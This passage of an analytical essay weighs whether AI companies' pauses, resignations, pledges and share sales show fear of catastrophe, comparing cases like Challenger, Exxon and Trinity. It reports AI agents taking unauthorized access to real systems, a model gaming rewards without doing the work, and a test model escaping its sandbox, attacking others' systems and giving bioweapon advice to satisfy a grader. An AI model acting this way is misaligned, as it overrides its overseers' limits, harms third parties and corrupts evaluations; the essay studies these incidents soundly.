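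An executive who dismissed the risk of extinction could have done all of this for business reasons. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and any of them might sue. Businesses also don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its authority. OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Both failings are product defects as well as dangers.

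OpenAI could even advertise the safety work, calling Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests designed to draw models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so 56% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the August pause as a positive sign. She argued that pacing AI development requires enough time to meet a reasonable standard of safety, not a delay of any fixed length, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is a sensible way to judge whether a pause makes people safer. But a short pause is weaker evidence of what executives believe than a long one, because more people would be willing to accept a short one.

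### What Anthropic stopped, and when

On July 30, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most of this training, but some of the riskiest exercises were still awaiting review.

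Anthropic told Axios, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), that it paused the training to give itself time to set up live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic ended up building similar systems that can interrupt a model in the middle of a task. Since the two rivals made similar repairs after similar accidents, they probably learned mostly from the accidents.

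Some of Anthropic's restraint is harder to explain that way because it came earlier. In February it threw away three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the work. In April it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

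In April, nobody was threatening to sue over break-ins by Claude, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported any. The company also kept much of this work private until August, so it can't have done the work mainly to impress the public. These acts are therefore better evidence than the August pause that Anthropic is really concerned about how its models behave.

These acts still don't show that a builder is concerned about extinction. Anthropic describes deliberately training a model on 80 flawed exercises as an experiment. In simulations the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other companies' systems, and gave advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. A company interested only in profit would pay a lot to avoid selling a model like that. It would also want to protect its models from theft, and Anthropic says one reason for its security work is that Mythos is valuable to well-resourced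 attackers.

### Fear of accidents and fear of extinction

The distinction applies to nearly everything the companies did in 2026. Suppose one executive puts the chance of extinction at 20% and another puts it at zero, and both see their agents hack a stranger's computers. Both will strengthen the sandbox. Their response shows that they take hacking seriously, but not how likely either thinks extinction is.

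The two fears overlap. An agent that ignores its limits to score well on a test is a small example of misalignment, which Evan Hubinger and others expect to become lethal in far more capable systems. OpenAI also looked beyond the incident in its August statement, saying that each advance will need stronger evidence of aligned behavior. But someone can believe that today's agents misbehave and still think engineers will always be able to contain them.

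You would learn more from an act that made sense only for someone who feared a larger catastrophe. For example, a company might refuse to train a model that had passed every test because it couldn't rule out that the next one would escape control. It might also give up a year's lead while its products were selling well and no incident had embarrassed it. None of the pauses in 2026 was such an act, since they lasted weeks, began after something had gone wrong, and ended once the companies had made repairs.

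This is only weak evidence that the executives are not worried, because a worried executive would also choose short pauses if they thought a long one would let a careless rival take the lead.

### The calls for a slowdown

In September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed giving independent evaluators more access to AI companies, coordinating the companies' pace of development, and seeking international agreements. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", and Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* lists Demis Hassabis as another supporter.

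*Pacing the Frontier*, the letter that more than 1,000 research staff had signed before the essay, called for something similar. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders signed it. They risked little by signing, since their employer publicly agreed with the letter's aim. Signing would mean more at a company whose chief executive opposed a slowdown.

A company gives up much less by calling for everyone to slow down together than by slowing down alone. If the others refuse, it carries on as before, and if they agree, it keeps its position relative to them. Letting in outside evaluators risks somewhat more, because they could find something embarrassing and the company would no longer control who knew about it.

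The investor Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the collapse of the American housing market in 2008, thinks the companies had selfish reasons. Vanguardia's *Crisis de gigantes en IA es 'pura exageración y palabrería'* (2026) lists the four points he made on X on September 13:

- Language models aren't AI and won't become AGI, so there is nothing to slow down.
- Competitors are advancing quickly, and a slowdown would protect the established companies.
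- Companies about to sell shares to the public need hype, and "we're so great it could be dangerous" is hype.
- A voluntary slowdown gives cover for a real slowdown in growth that the companies can't control, just as their share sales seem to be receding.

His point about competitors is the strongest. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, also worries that large AI companies could use coordination to keep out cheaper rivals. The executives who objected to a joint slowdown had commercial reasons too. Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells the chips that faster development requires, and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is trying to catch up with the leaders. If everyone's position matches their interests, you can't learn much about the danger from those positions.

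But this explains the calls better than it explains the pauses. A joint slowdown would hold back OpenAI's competitors too, whereas a pause by OpenAI alone gives them time to catch up.

Events since September have weakened Burry's last point, at least as it applies to Anthropic. The company listed its shares on November 19, and The Tech Portal reports that its revenue was 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. OpenAI fits his account better, since it has put off its listing until next year. Altman said the work on safety made this an "ill-advised moment" to go public, an explanation that either a worried executive or one disappointed by his company's growth would give.

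If the slowdown calls were meant as hype, they seem to have frightened investors more than they excited them. According to Business Today, many investors sold shares and prices fell, while OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. An executive whose warnings could lower the price of her own shares risks losing money by speaking. However, neither company had listed shares at the time, so nobody can say how much their founders lost, if anything.

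Even if Burry is right that the calls are self-serving, they aren't evidence of safety. If builders would make them whether or not they were worried, the calls are almost no evidence either way.

### Resignations that gave up money

Daniel Kokotajlo made the clearest sacrifice by an individual. He worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 after losing confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise never to criticize it, and those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although by his own account the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He later told the New York Times that he saw a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

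After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the policy and let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo didn't know this would happen when he refused to sign, so it doesn't weaken his refusal as evidence of how much danger he saw. An employee who saw little danger would almost certainly have signed and kept the money. Few people would give up 85% of what they own purely because they object to being silenced.

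Jacob Coxon also gave up money by resigning from Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested. Nobody has published what the shares were worth. A researcher with his experience could earn a great deal elsewhere, so the loss may have mattered less to him than it would to most people.

Other departures are much harder to interpret. By August 2026 OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios. People leave jobs because they are tired, have quarreled with a manager or have a better offer. Names and titles don't show what any of them gave up or why.

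At a large company, the news that somebody has resigned in protest is almost no evidence about the risk from AI. In the earlier example, an engineer had a 1.24% chance of making a costly exit in a given year if the risk was high, and a 0.48% chance if it was low. A company with 1,000 such engineers would expect about 12 of these exits a year if the risk was high and about five if it was low. If the engineers decide independently, at least one will leave in 99% of years even if the risk is low.

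Resignations are subject to a reverse form of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most pessimistic person acts rather than the most optimistic. When 1,000 engineers can resign, the most frightened will probably do so. To judge what a resignation shows about risk, you need to know how many others could have resigned and didn't.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Skeptics can also cite acts that hurt the builder as evidence against the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a commitment to pause if the company's safeguards weren't adequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer hold back on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

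Anthropic's change is better evidence that it expects its rivals to continue than that it thinks AI is safe. A builder who was still terrified of AI would also want to escape a promise to pause if she believed her rivals would go on regardless, because pausing would leave the technology to them.

It also shows that the original promise was weak evidence that Anthropic was worried. A company that promises to stop gives up nothing until the condition is met and it has to stop, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments. An unworried company could have made the same promise to attract cautious recruits, planning to change it later.

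Six months after dropping the pledge in February, Anthropic paused some of its training for safety. The pause lasted only weeks and fell short of what the old policy had seemed to promise, but it shows that dropping the pledge did not mean an end to such pauses.

Hindustan Times reported that Amodei made a new promise on the day of Anthropic's listing. The company would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise has the same weakness as the old one until Anthropic has to give up something significant to keep it.

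### Anthropic's bill for computing power

Keeping it could become very expensive. Anthropic has signed contracts worth about $900.9 billion, mostly for computing capacity, equipment and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The total equals 13 years of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, so the company can't pay it without growing much larger. Some of the contracts include conditions or rights to cancel, and the payments are spread over many years.

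These contracts are strong evidence that Anthropic expects enormous demand for AI, but poor evidence about the risk of extinction. Roughly half the money is due after 2030. If everyone were dead by then, nobody would collect it, so fear of extinction is no reason to avoid that debt.

The contracts change what Anthropic's later conduct shows about its leaders' beliefs. Suppose they would once have lost 10% of what they value by stopping, and would now lose 40% because the company might go bankrupt. If stopping would end the danger, it was once worthwhile to them at any risk of catastrophe above 10%, but is now worthwhile only above 40%. Continuing next year would therefore be weaker evidence that they think the risk is low than it would have been before they signed, while a long pause would be stronger evidence that they think it is high.

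### What the founders sold and kept

Anthropic's seven founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing at $83 apiece, for nearly $2 billion in all. The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* notes that existing shareholders sold nothing in the year's other big technology listings, by SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras. The sale could suggest that the founders had lost faith in the company, or that they wanted to enjoy their money while there was time.

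The size of the sale makes both readings doubtful. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO* reports that Amodei still holds 202.8 million shares and stock units directly and controls another 35.9 million through trusts. He therefore sold about 1.4% of the total for $280 million, and the rest was worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. Almost anyone with that much money in one company would want to move some elsewhere, whatever they thought about AI.

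Keeping the rest of their shares doesn't show much confidence either, because the founders had little choice. The terms of the listing bar them from selling most of their shares for up to 365 days. American law also forbids executives to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. If Amodei concluded from a secret test result that the next model was dangerous, he couldn't legally sell because of it. The founders also don't need these shares to stay in charge, since a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes.

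Malmendier and Tate's method would work better after the restrictions on selling end, in late 2027. A founder who was free to sell but kept nearly all of their holdings would be showing unusual faith in the company.

Employees had more freedom to sell their shares before the listing. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that in 2025 Anthropic let staff with at least two years at the company sell up to a fifth of their shares, capped at $2 million each, at a $61.5 billion valuation. In a later sale at a $350 billion valuation, employees sold less than the $6 billion of shares that investors wanted because many preferred to wait for the listing, according to Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, which cites Bloomberg.

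Employees who kept their shares could still have believed there was a serious risk of catastrophe, though a skeptic might say they would have sold if they expected the world to end. Suppose an employee expects her shares to be worth four times as much in a year. If she cares only about the average result, she should wait unless she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that everyone will die first. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is far too low to make her sell.

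### Why market prices say little about extinction

Some people judge the risk of catastrophe by how the market values AI companies. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting all its stock options, and it seems odd that they would value a company so highly if it might kill them.

Someone with $100 to invest for ten years might choose between shares in an AI company and a government bond. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that everyone will die before the ten years are up, in which case neither will pay anything. The danger lowers the expected value of both by a fifth and gives her no reason to prefer one to the other. She chooses by comparing what they will pay if the world survives, and AI shares may look excellent in that case. Tyler Cowen's challenge to short the market fails for the same reason.

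The fall in share prices after the September slowdown calls is hard to interpret. Investors may have sold because slower development would delay profits, a reason to sell even for those who thought the danger was imaginary.

Fear of extinction should affect a different choice, whether to save at all. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2023) build on this in *AGI and the EMH*, whose title refers to the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know. If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save, and borrowers must offer higher interest to attract their money. If people expect AI to make them rich, they also have less reason to save, because they will have plenty later. A simplified version of the relationship is:

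real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation, and γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose impatience is 1%, growth is 2% and γ is 1, so the real rate is 3%. A 20% chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2% a year, and if everybody expected this, the rate would rise to 5.2%. Long-term real rates were low when Chow and his co-authors wrote, so they concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI, whether safe or deadly, within the next 30 years.

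The main objection is that very few people can move interest rates, and those who fear extinction have little to gain by trying. A frightened investor can borrow money and spend it now, but lenders will ask for collateral, and she can enjoy only so much extra spending this year. She can also bet that interest rates will rise, but that bet pays off only if other investors come to share her fear while she still has time to use the winnings. Low rates might therefore persist even if a well-informed minority feared extinction.

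High rates would be just as hard to interpret. In the example, the rate would also be 5.2% if nobody feared extinction but people expected growth of 4.2% instead of 2%. Heavy borrowing by governments, or by companies building data centers, could raise it too. Interest rates also can't show what builders believe, because they reflect the views of millions of savers, most of whom have never seen an unreleased model.

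### The acts ranked

The table ranks these acts by how much evidence each gives about whether the people involved expect a catastrophe. The ranking is a judgment, based mostly on whether someone who saw little danger would have done the same.

| Act | What it cost | Would someone who saw little risk have done it? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo refuses to sign away his right to criticize OpenAI | About 85% of his family's wealth, as he then believed | Very unlikely | He kept the shares after OpenAI changed its policy |
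| Coxon resigns before his shares vest | An unknown stake in Anthropic | Unlikely, but he could find other well-paid work | Amodei has publicly agreed with much of what he said |
| Anthropic freezes training changes and reassigns staff in April | About a month of changes to training, and most new features | Quite possibly, to improve its products and security | Most teams had met their targets by early summer |
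| OpenAI holds back its largest training run | Some weeks of delay | Probably, after the Hugging Face break-in | Restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training in August | Several weeks of some training | Probably, after its own incidents | Most had resumed by August 31 |
| OpenAI pauses again in September and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 11 days of training and a delayed product | Probably, because customers want obedient agents | Training resumed on October 1, and GPT-6.2 came out on November 17 |
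| Leaders and staff call for a joint slowdown | Little, unless others agree | Often, if it protects their lead | Amodei promised on listing day to pace development |
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Some of its reputation for caution | Yes, and so would a worried builder in a race | It has since paused some training without the promise |
| Anthropic signs contracts for computing power | About $900.9 billion over many years | Yes, and so would a worried builder who expected high demand | About $70.7 billion is due by the end of September 2027 |
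| Anthropic's founders sell some shares and keep the rest | Little | Yes, and so would a worried founder | They may not sell most of the rest for up to a year |

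## How the same inference did in past cases

We now know whether the danger was real in several older industries, so we can check whether an outsider would have judged it correctly by watching the insiders. The table sorts seven cases by what the insiders did and what happened.

| | The danger was real | The danger was absent, or smaller than feared |
|---|---|---|
| **Insiders continued** | Mortgage securitization before the 2007 crash; the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986; Exxon and global warming; the Titan submersible in 2023 | The Trinity atomic bomb test in 1945 |
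| **Insiders stopped** | DuPont and ozone-destroying chemicals, from 1988 | The pause in recombinant DNA research in 1974 |

Someone who assumed that insiders would stop if the danger were serious would have been right about Trinity and wrong about the other four cases in the top row. The inference can fail because insiders know about a danger and carry on anyway, or because they sincerely misjudge it.

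### Mortgage managers who bought second homes

In the years before the financial crisis, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. House prices in 20 large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later assumed that the bankers had seen the crash coming and carried on for the bonuses. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this by looking at what the bankers did with their own homes.

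Researchers picked 400 mid-level managers in mortgage securitization from the registration list for the industry's largest conference in early 2006, and used public records to trace the homes each had bought and sold. They compared the managers with 400 equity analysts, who worked for similar firms but didn't cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who didn't specialize in real estate. A manager's job might reward her for packaging bad loans, but she would lose her own money on an overpriced house. If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more.

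They did neither. In 2005 the managers bought about 12 second homes or more expensive replacements for every 100 homeowners in their group, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Adjusted for age and for how many people already owned several homes, the gap with the analysts is too large to attribute to chance, but the gap with the lawyers is not. The managers also sold homes less often that year than either group. From 2000 to 2010, their combined return on homes and cash was about 4.5 percentage points lower than the analysts'.

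Managers at firms that issued the securities were closer to the product, but they did worse with their own homes than managers at firms that bought the securities. In Southern California, where prices rose and fell much more than in New York, the managers were even more eager to buy, relative to the analysts.

Cheng and colleagues looked for signs that the managers were more cautious than they seemed. The managers didn't seem to have shifted the risk to their lenders by borrowing more, since they typically borrowed about 80% of the price throughout the period, much as the other groups did. Nor did they seem to have known that their bonuses wouldn't last. The homes they bought weren't noticeably cheaper relative to their incomes, and they sold many of them during the crash.

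Public records can't show whether a manager also bet against housing on the stock market. Home purchases also don't show what the managers thought of subprime loans, which were made to risky borrowers. People who issued mortgage securities called them garbage in emails that later came out in lawsuits. A manager could have known the loans were poor and still thought house prices would never fall nationwide.

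The first link held in this case, since an outsider who inferred from the managers' continued work that they expected no crash would have been right. The second link failed because their belief was wrong. The two-link calculation assumed that a fair judge is three times as likely to worry when the danger is high as when it is low. Judging by what they did with their own homes, the managers worried no more than analysts and lawyers who had no inside knowledge, so their calm just before a crash was no better evidence of safety than anyone else's.

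### What NASA's managers didn't hear

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

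An outsider who watched NASA launch Challenger could learn only what the decision-makers believed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that they hadn't heard the most serious warnings. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. Thiokol's management first backed the engineers and then reversed itself, and a NASA project manager decided not to raise the matter with his superiors. The decision-makers also didn't know that NASA had waived a restriction on the seals for six flights in a row. The commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

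The decision to launch Challenger probably reflected what the top officials believed, and they were wrong because the engineers' knowledge never reached them. It is less clear that NASA's managers believed their own estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a shuttle on any flight. Feynman thought they might have quoted it to keep government money coming, or might have sincerely believed it.

O-rings had eroded on earlier shuttle flights, and officials treated the safe return of those flights as evidence that some erosion was acceptable. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The shuttle made 24 flights without a loss before Challenger, but it had a 79% chance of doing so even if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right. Someone who started out thinking the engineers' and managers' figures were equally likely to be right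 should therefore have raised their confidence in the managers' figure only from 50% to 56%.

Both figures were too low. Westgard's *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (2011) quotes a newspaper report on a later NASA study, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the shuttle had only a 7% chance of surviving its first 24 flights, and even the engineers, the worried insiders, had underestimated the danger about tenfold. Hamlin's *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights because NASA hadn't dealt with its main causes. It fell a great deal only after disasters had made those causes obvious.

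At NASA, the managers' estimate of the risk was a thousand times lower than the engineers'. If Samuel Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior staff, Anthropic has a different problem, because its leaders have heard the warnings and kept building AI anyway.

### Exxon's accurate forecasts

Exxon is the clearest of these cases in which insiders knew of the danger and continued. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) collected 16 temperature projections that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 in seven internal memos and five published papers. Between 63% and 83% of the projections accurately predicted later warming, depending on the method of comparison. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade.

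One of these projections appeared in a 1982 briefing that circulated widely among Exxon's managers. In public, however, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and disparaged climate models. It also claimed not to know when human-caused warming would become detectable, although its own scientists had correctly predicted that it would around 2000.

Someone who inferred from Exxon's continued oil production that its experts saw no danger would have been wrong. Most of the harm from warming would fall on other people, decades later, while the profits came at once. An executive who cared mainly about her own company could therefore be certain of serious warming and still prefer to keep producing oil.

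The documents show what the scientists wrote and what managers received, but not what each executive believed. Some may have talked themselves out of believing the forecasts. Two of the three authors have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns against the industry, but anyone can check the forecasts against the temperature record.

The Exxon case helps the skeptic about AI less than it might seem to. The insider argument requires a company that warns the public of a catastrophe while its private evidence points to safety. None of the seven cases fits that description, and Exxon was alarmed in private while it appeared calm in public. Its forecasts were also only about as good as those of academic and government scientists. An outsider would have learned more about the climate from scientific journals than from Exxon's conduct.

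### The builder who went down with his submersible

Defenders of the insider argument say that AI builders must think the danger is small, because they and their families would die in a catastrophe too. Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, also risked his own life on something he built. He designed and piloted the Titan submersible, and died with his four passengers when it imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic in June 2023.

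The US Coast Guard concluded that the deaths were preventable and that Rush had ignored safety warnings, according to WBHM's *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company's CEO*. People had repeatedly told him how dangerous the vessel was, Deliso (2025) reports in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* adds that the submersible never had the independent review that is standard practice. When money ran short, OceanGate left it outdoors over a Canadian winter, and the changes in temperature weakened the hull.

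Few signals of a builder's confidence carry more personal risk than boarding his own machine. Rush's presence on board is strong evidence that he expected to come back, though he might also have accepted a risk that most people would refuse, as test pilots do. It was very poor evidence that the hull was safe. Fear of death gives a builder a reason to judge the danger correctly but not the ability to do so, and it didn't make Rush listen to people who had judged it better.

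### The bomb test that didn't ignite the atmosphere

The closest precedent for AI is the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction and burn up the atmosphere. Like the builders of AI, the bomb's builders themselves raised the possibility that their work could kill everyone, and they continued it.

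Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations. According to Nautilus, he said in 1982 that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", though by then he had known the outcome for almost 40 years. His estimates indicated that the bomb wouldn't produce enough heat or pressure to ignite the atmosphere. But Physics Today points out that nobody had measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse, so the physicists couldn't rule it out. They tested the bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere didn't ignite.

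Teller and two colleagues set out the full argument in a report the next year. The report, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concluded that however hot the air became, it would lose energy through radiation faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

Both links held in this case. The physicists continued because they thought the danger was negligible, and they were right. An outsider who knew how bad they considered the catastrophe could also have inferred their belief with unusual confidence. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, later said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Someone who thinks this has a break-even risk close to zero, so if he goes ahead, he must believe the risk is tiny.

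The same inference fails for the AI builders who give the strongest warnings. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% and still works at Anthropic. Either he doesn't mean the number or he would accept a far higher risk than Compton would. Either way, his staying doesn't show that he thinks the danger is negligible.

We know from the physics, which any trained person can check, that the Trinity test was safe. Everyone's survival doesn't show this by itself, because the test would probably have gone well even if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been one in three. Nobody has produced a comparable calculation, accepted by the field, showing that a superintelligence couldn't escape human control.

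### Two groups that stopped

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that the resulting organisms might spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to suspend such research until they had assessed the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes this pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says everyone observed it. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, and the work then resumed under safety guidelines.

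An outsider would have been right to conclude from the pause that these scientists were worried, but this time their worry seems to have been greater than the danger. Laboratories have used the technique for half a century without causing the epidemics that people feared. The precautions may be part of the reason, so it is hard to say how much the scientists overestimated the risk. By 1977, Berg himself was unsure about the pause. According to Distillations, he told an interviewer that it had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would say if he had to decide again.

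The scientists gave up little by pausing, so the pause didn't show that they thought a disaster was likely. It lasted only months, no company was yet selling products made with the technique, and because everyone stopped together, nobody fell behind a rival. An AI company that stops alone gives up much more, so a long pause by one company would suggest greater fear than the biologists' pause did.

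DuPont took much longer to stop. It invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and air conditioners. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1975 the company promised to stop making them if they proved a threat to health. Like Anthropic's old promise to pause, this didn't require the company to do anything until the company itself decided that the condition was met. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* quotes a letter of March 4, 1988, in which DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, repeated the promise to US senators but told them that the evidence didn't yet call for dramatic cuts.

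Three weeks later DuPont announced that it would phase out the chemicals, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The company said new findings about ozone loss had convinced it that the 50% cuts in a recent international treaty weren't enough. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and was giving up sales of $600 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

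Someone who judged the danger by DuPont's conduct would have thought it modest at the beginning of March and grave by the end, though the ozone layer hadn't changed in those three weeks. For years before that, DuPont had belonged in the same cell of the table as Exxon. An outsider who took the danger seriously only once DuPont stopped would have waited until after scientists had measured the damage.

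The decision was also weaker evidence of danger than the lost sales suggest, because a company that cared nothing for the ozone layer might have made the same choice. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests, under pressure from the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of regulation at home. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and an international ban would create a market for more profitable replacements. DuPont patented a way to make the leading substitute in 1980, and it applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty, according to Dialogue Earth.

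DuPont could give up one refrigerant and sell another to the same customers, but AI builders have no obvious substitute to sell. A company that stopped developing more capable AI would have to persuade its customers to accept less capable systems while its rivals offered better ones. Even if evidence of danger became as strong as the evidence about ozone, AI companies might not respond as DuPont did.

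### Why the table gives no base rate

The danger was real in four of the five cases in which insiders continued. That 80% rate greatly overstates how often the products that companies go on selling are dangerous, because people remember disasters and study them for decades but rarely write histories of products that worked.

A made-up example shows how much selective coverage can distort a list of past cases. Suppose companies continue with 10,000 products, and 100 of them cause a disaster. If historians wrote about 40 of those disasters and only 10 of the 9,900 harmless products, the histories would contain 50 cases, 80% of them disasters, although the true rate is 1%.

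The table is no better as a source for the likelihood ratio. Insiders continued in four of the five cases of real danger and in one of the two others. Taken literally, those figures give a ratio of 1.6, which would make continuing evidence of danger. But moving a single case to another cell or choosing different cases could reverse that conclusion.

People also choose cases for the lessons they seem to offer. For example, people sometimes cite the Asilomar conference as a success in dealing with a new technology's dangers, so the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commissioned Katja Grace to check whether the basic story was true. A pause that achieved nothing would be less likely to be studied.

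Stopped projects are the hardest to count. If a company quietly drops a product, usually nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. We can judge the case of CFCs because people had already released enough to damage the ozone layer, and the case of recombinant DNA because the research resumed.

No list of past cases can include human extinction. If people had taken ten gambles, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have had a 35% chance of surviving them all. The survivors' records would show no extinction, just as they would if the gambles had been perfectly safe.

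A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. The Titan case shows that builders can misjudge a danger even when an accident would kill them, and the case of the mortgage managers shows that insiders can fail to see a crash coming even with their own money at stake. Neither case shows how often such mistakes happen.

### The best case for the skeptic

The products missing from the table are the skeptic's best evidence. Companies sell millions of different products, and hardly any of them cause a catastrophe. Someone who predicted a catastrophe knowing only that a company was still selling a product would nearly always be wrong.

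This is a good reason to start with a low probability of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that makers' conduct is informative. Most products cause no catastrophe because they aren't capable of causing one. A company that makes ladders would keep making them whether or not its managers were good judges of catastrophic risk, so its success isn't evidence of how they would behave if their product could destroy a city.

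The record also consists almost entirely of makers who said their products were safe. AI builders say theirs might kill everyone, which puts them in a much smaller group. Suppose 1,000 out of a million products will cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that 1 in 20 of their makers warns the public, since most behave more like Exxon, and that only 1 in 10,000 makers of harmless products issues such a warning. Makers would then issue 50 warnings about dangerous products and roughly 100 about harmless ones. A maker's warning would therefore raise the probability that its product will cause a catastrophe from 0.1% to 33%.

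A skeptic can reply that warnings are good for business in this industry. If 1 in 1,000 makers of harmless products issued one, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and 50 true ones, and the probability that a product with a warning is harmful would be about 5%. That is much lower than 33%, but still about 50 times the rate for products in general.

Nobody knows how often makers are right when they warn that their own work could cause a catastrophe, because so few have done so. The nearest case is the Trinity nuclear test of 1945, before which physicists considered whether the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. It didn't, but their calculations had already given them good reason to expect that.

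A skeptic could avoid the problem by arguing that AI builders would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, so the warnings are not evidence of danger. The skeptic would then use the low starting rate for ordinary products, but would need evidence about the technology itself to show that AI could do only about as much harm as an ordinary product.
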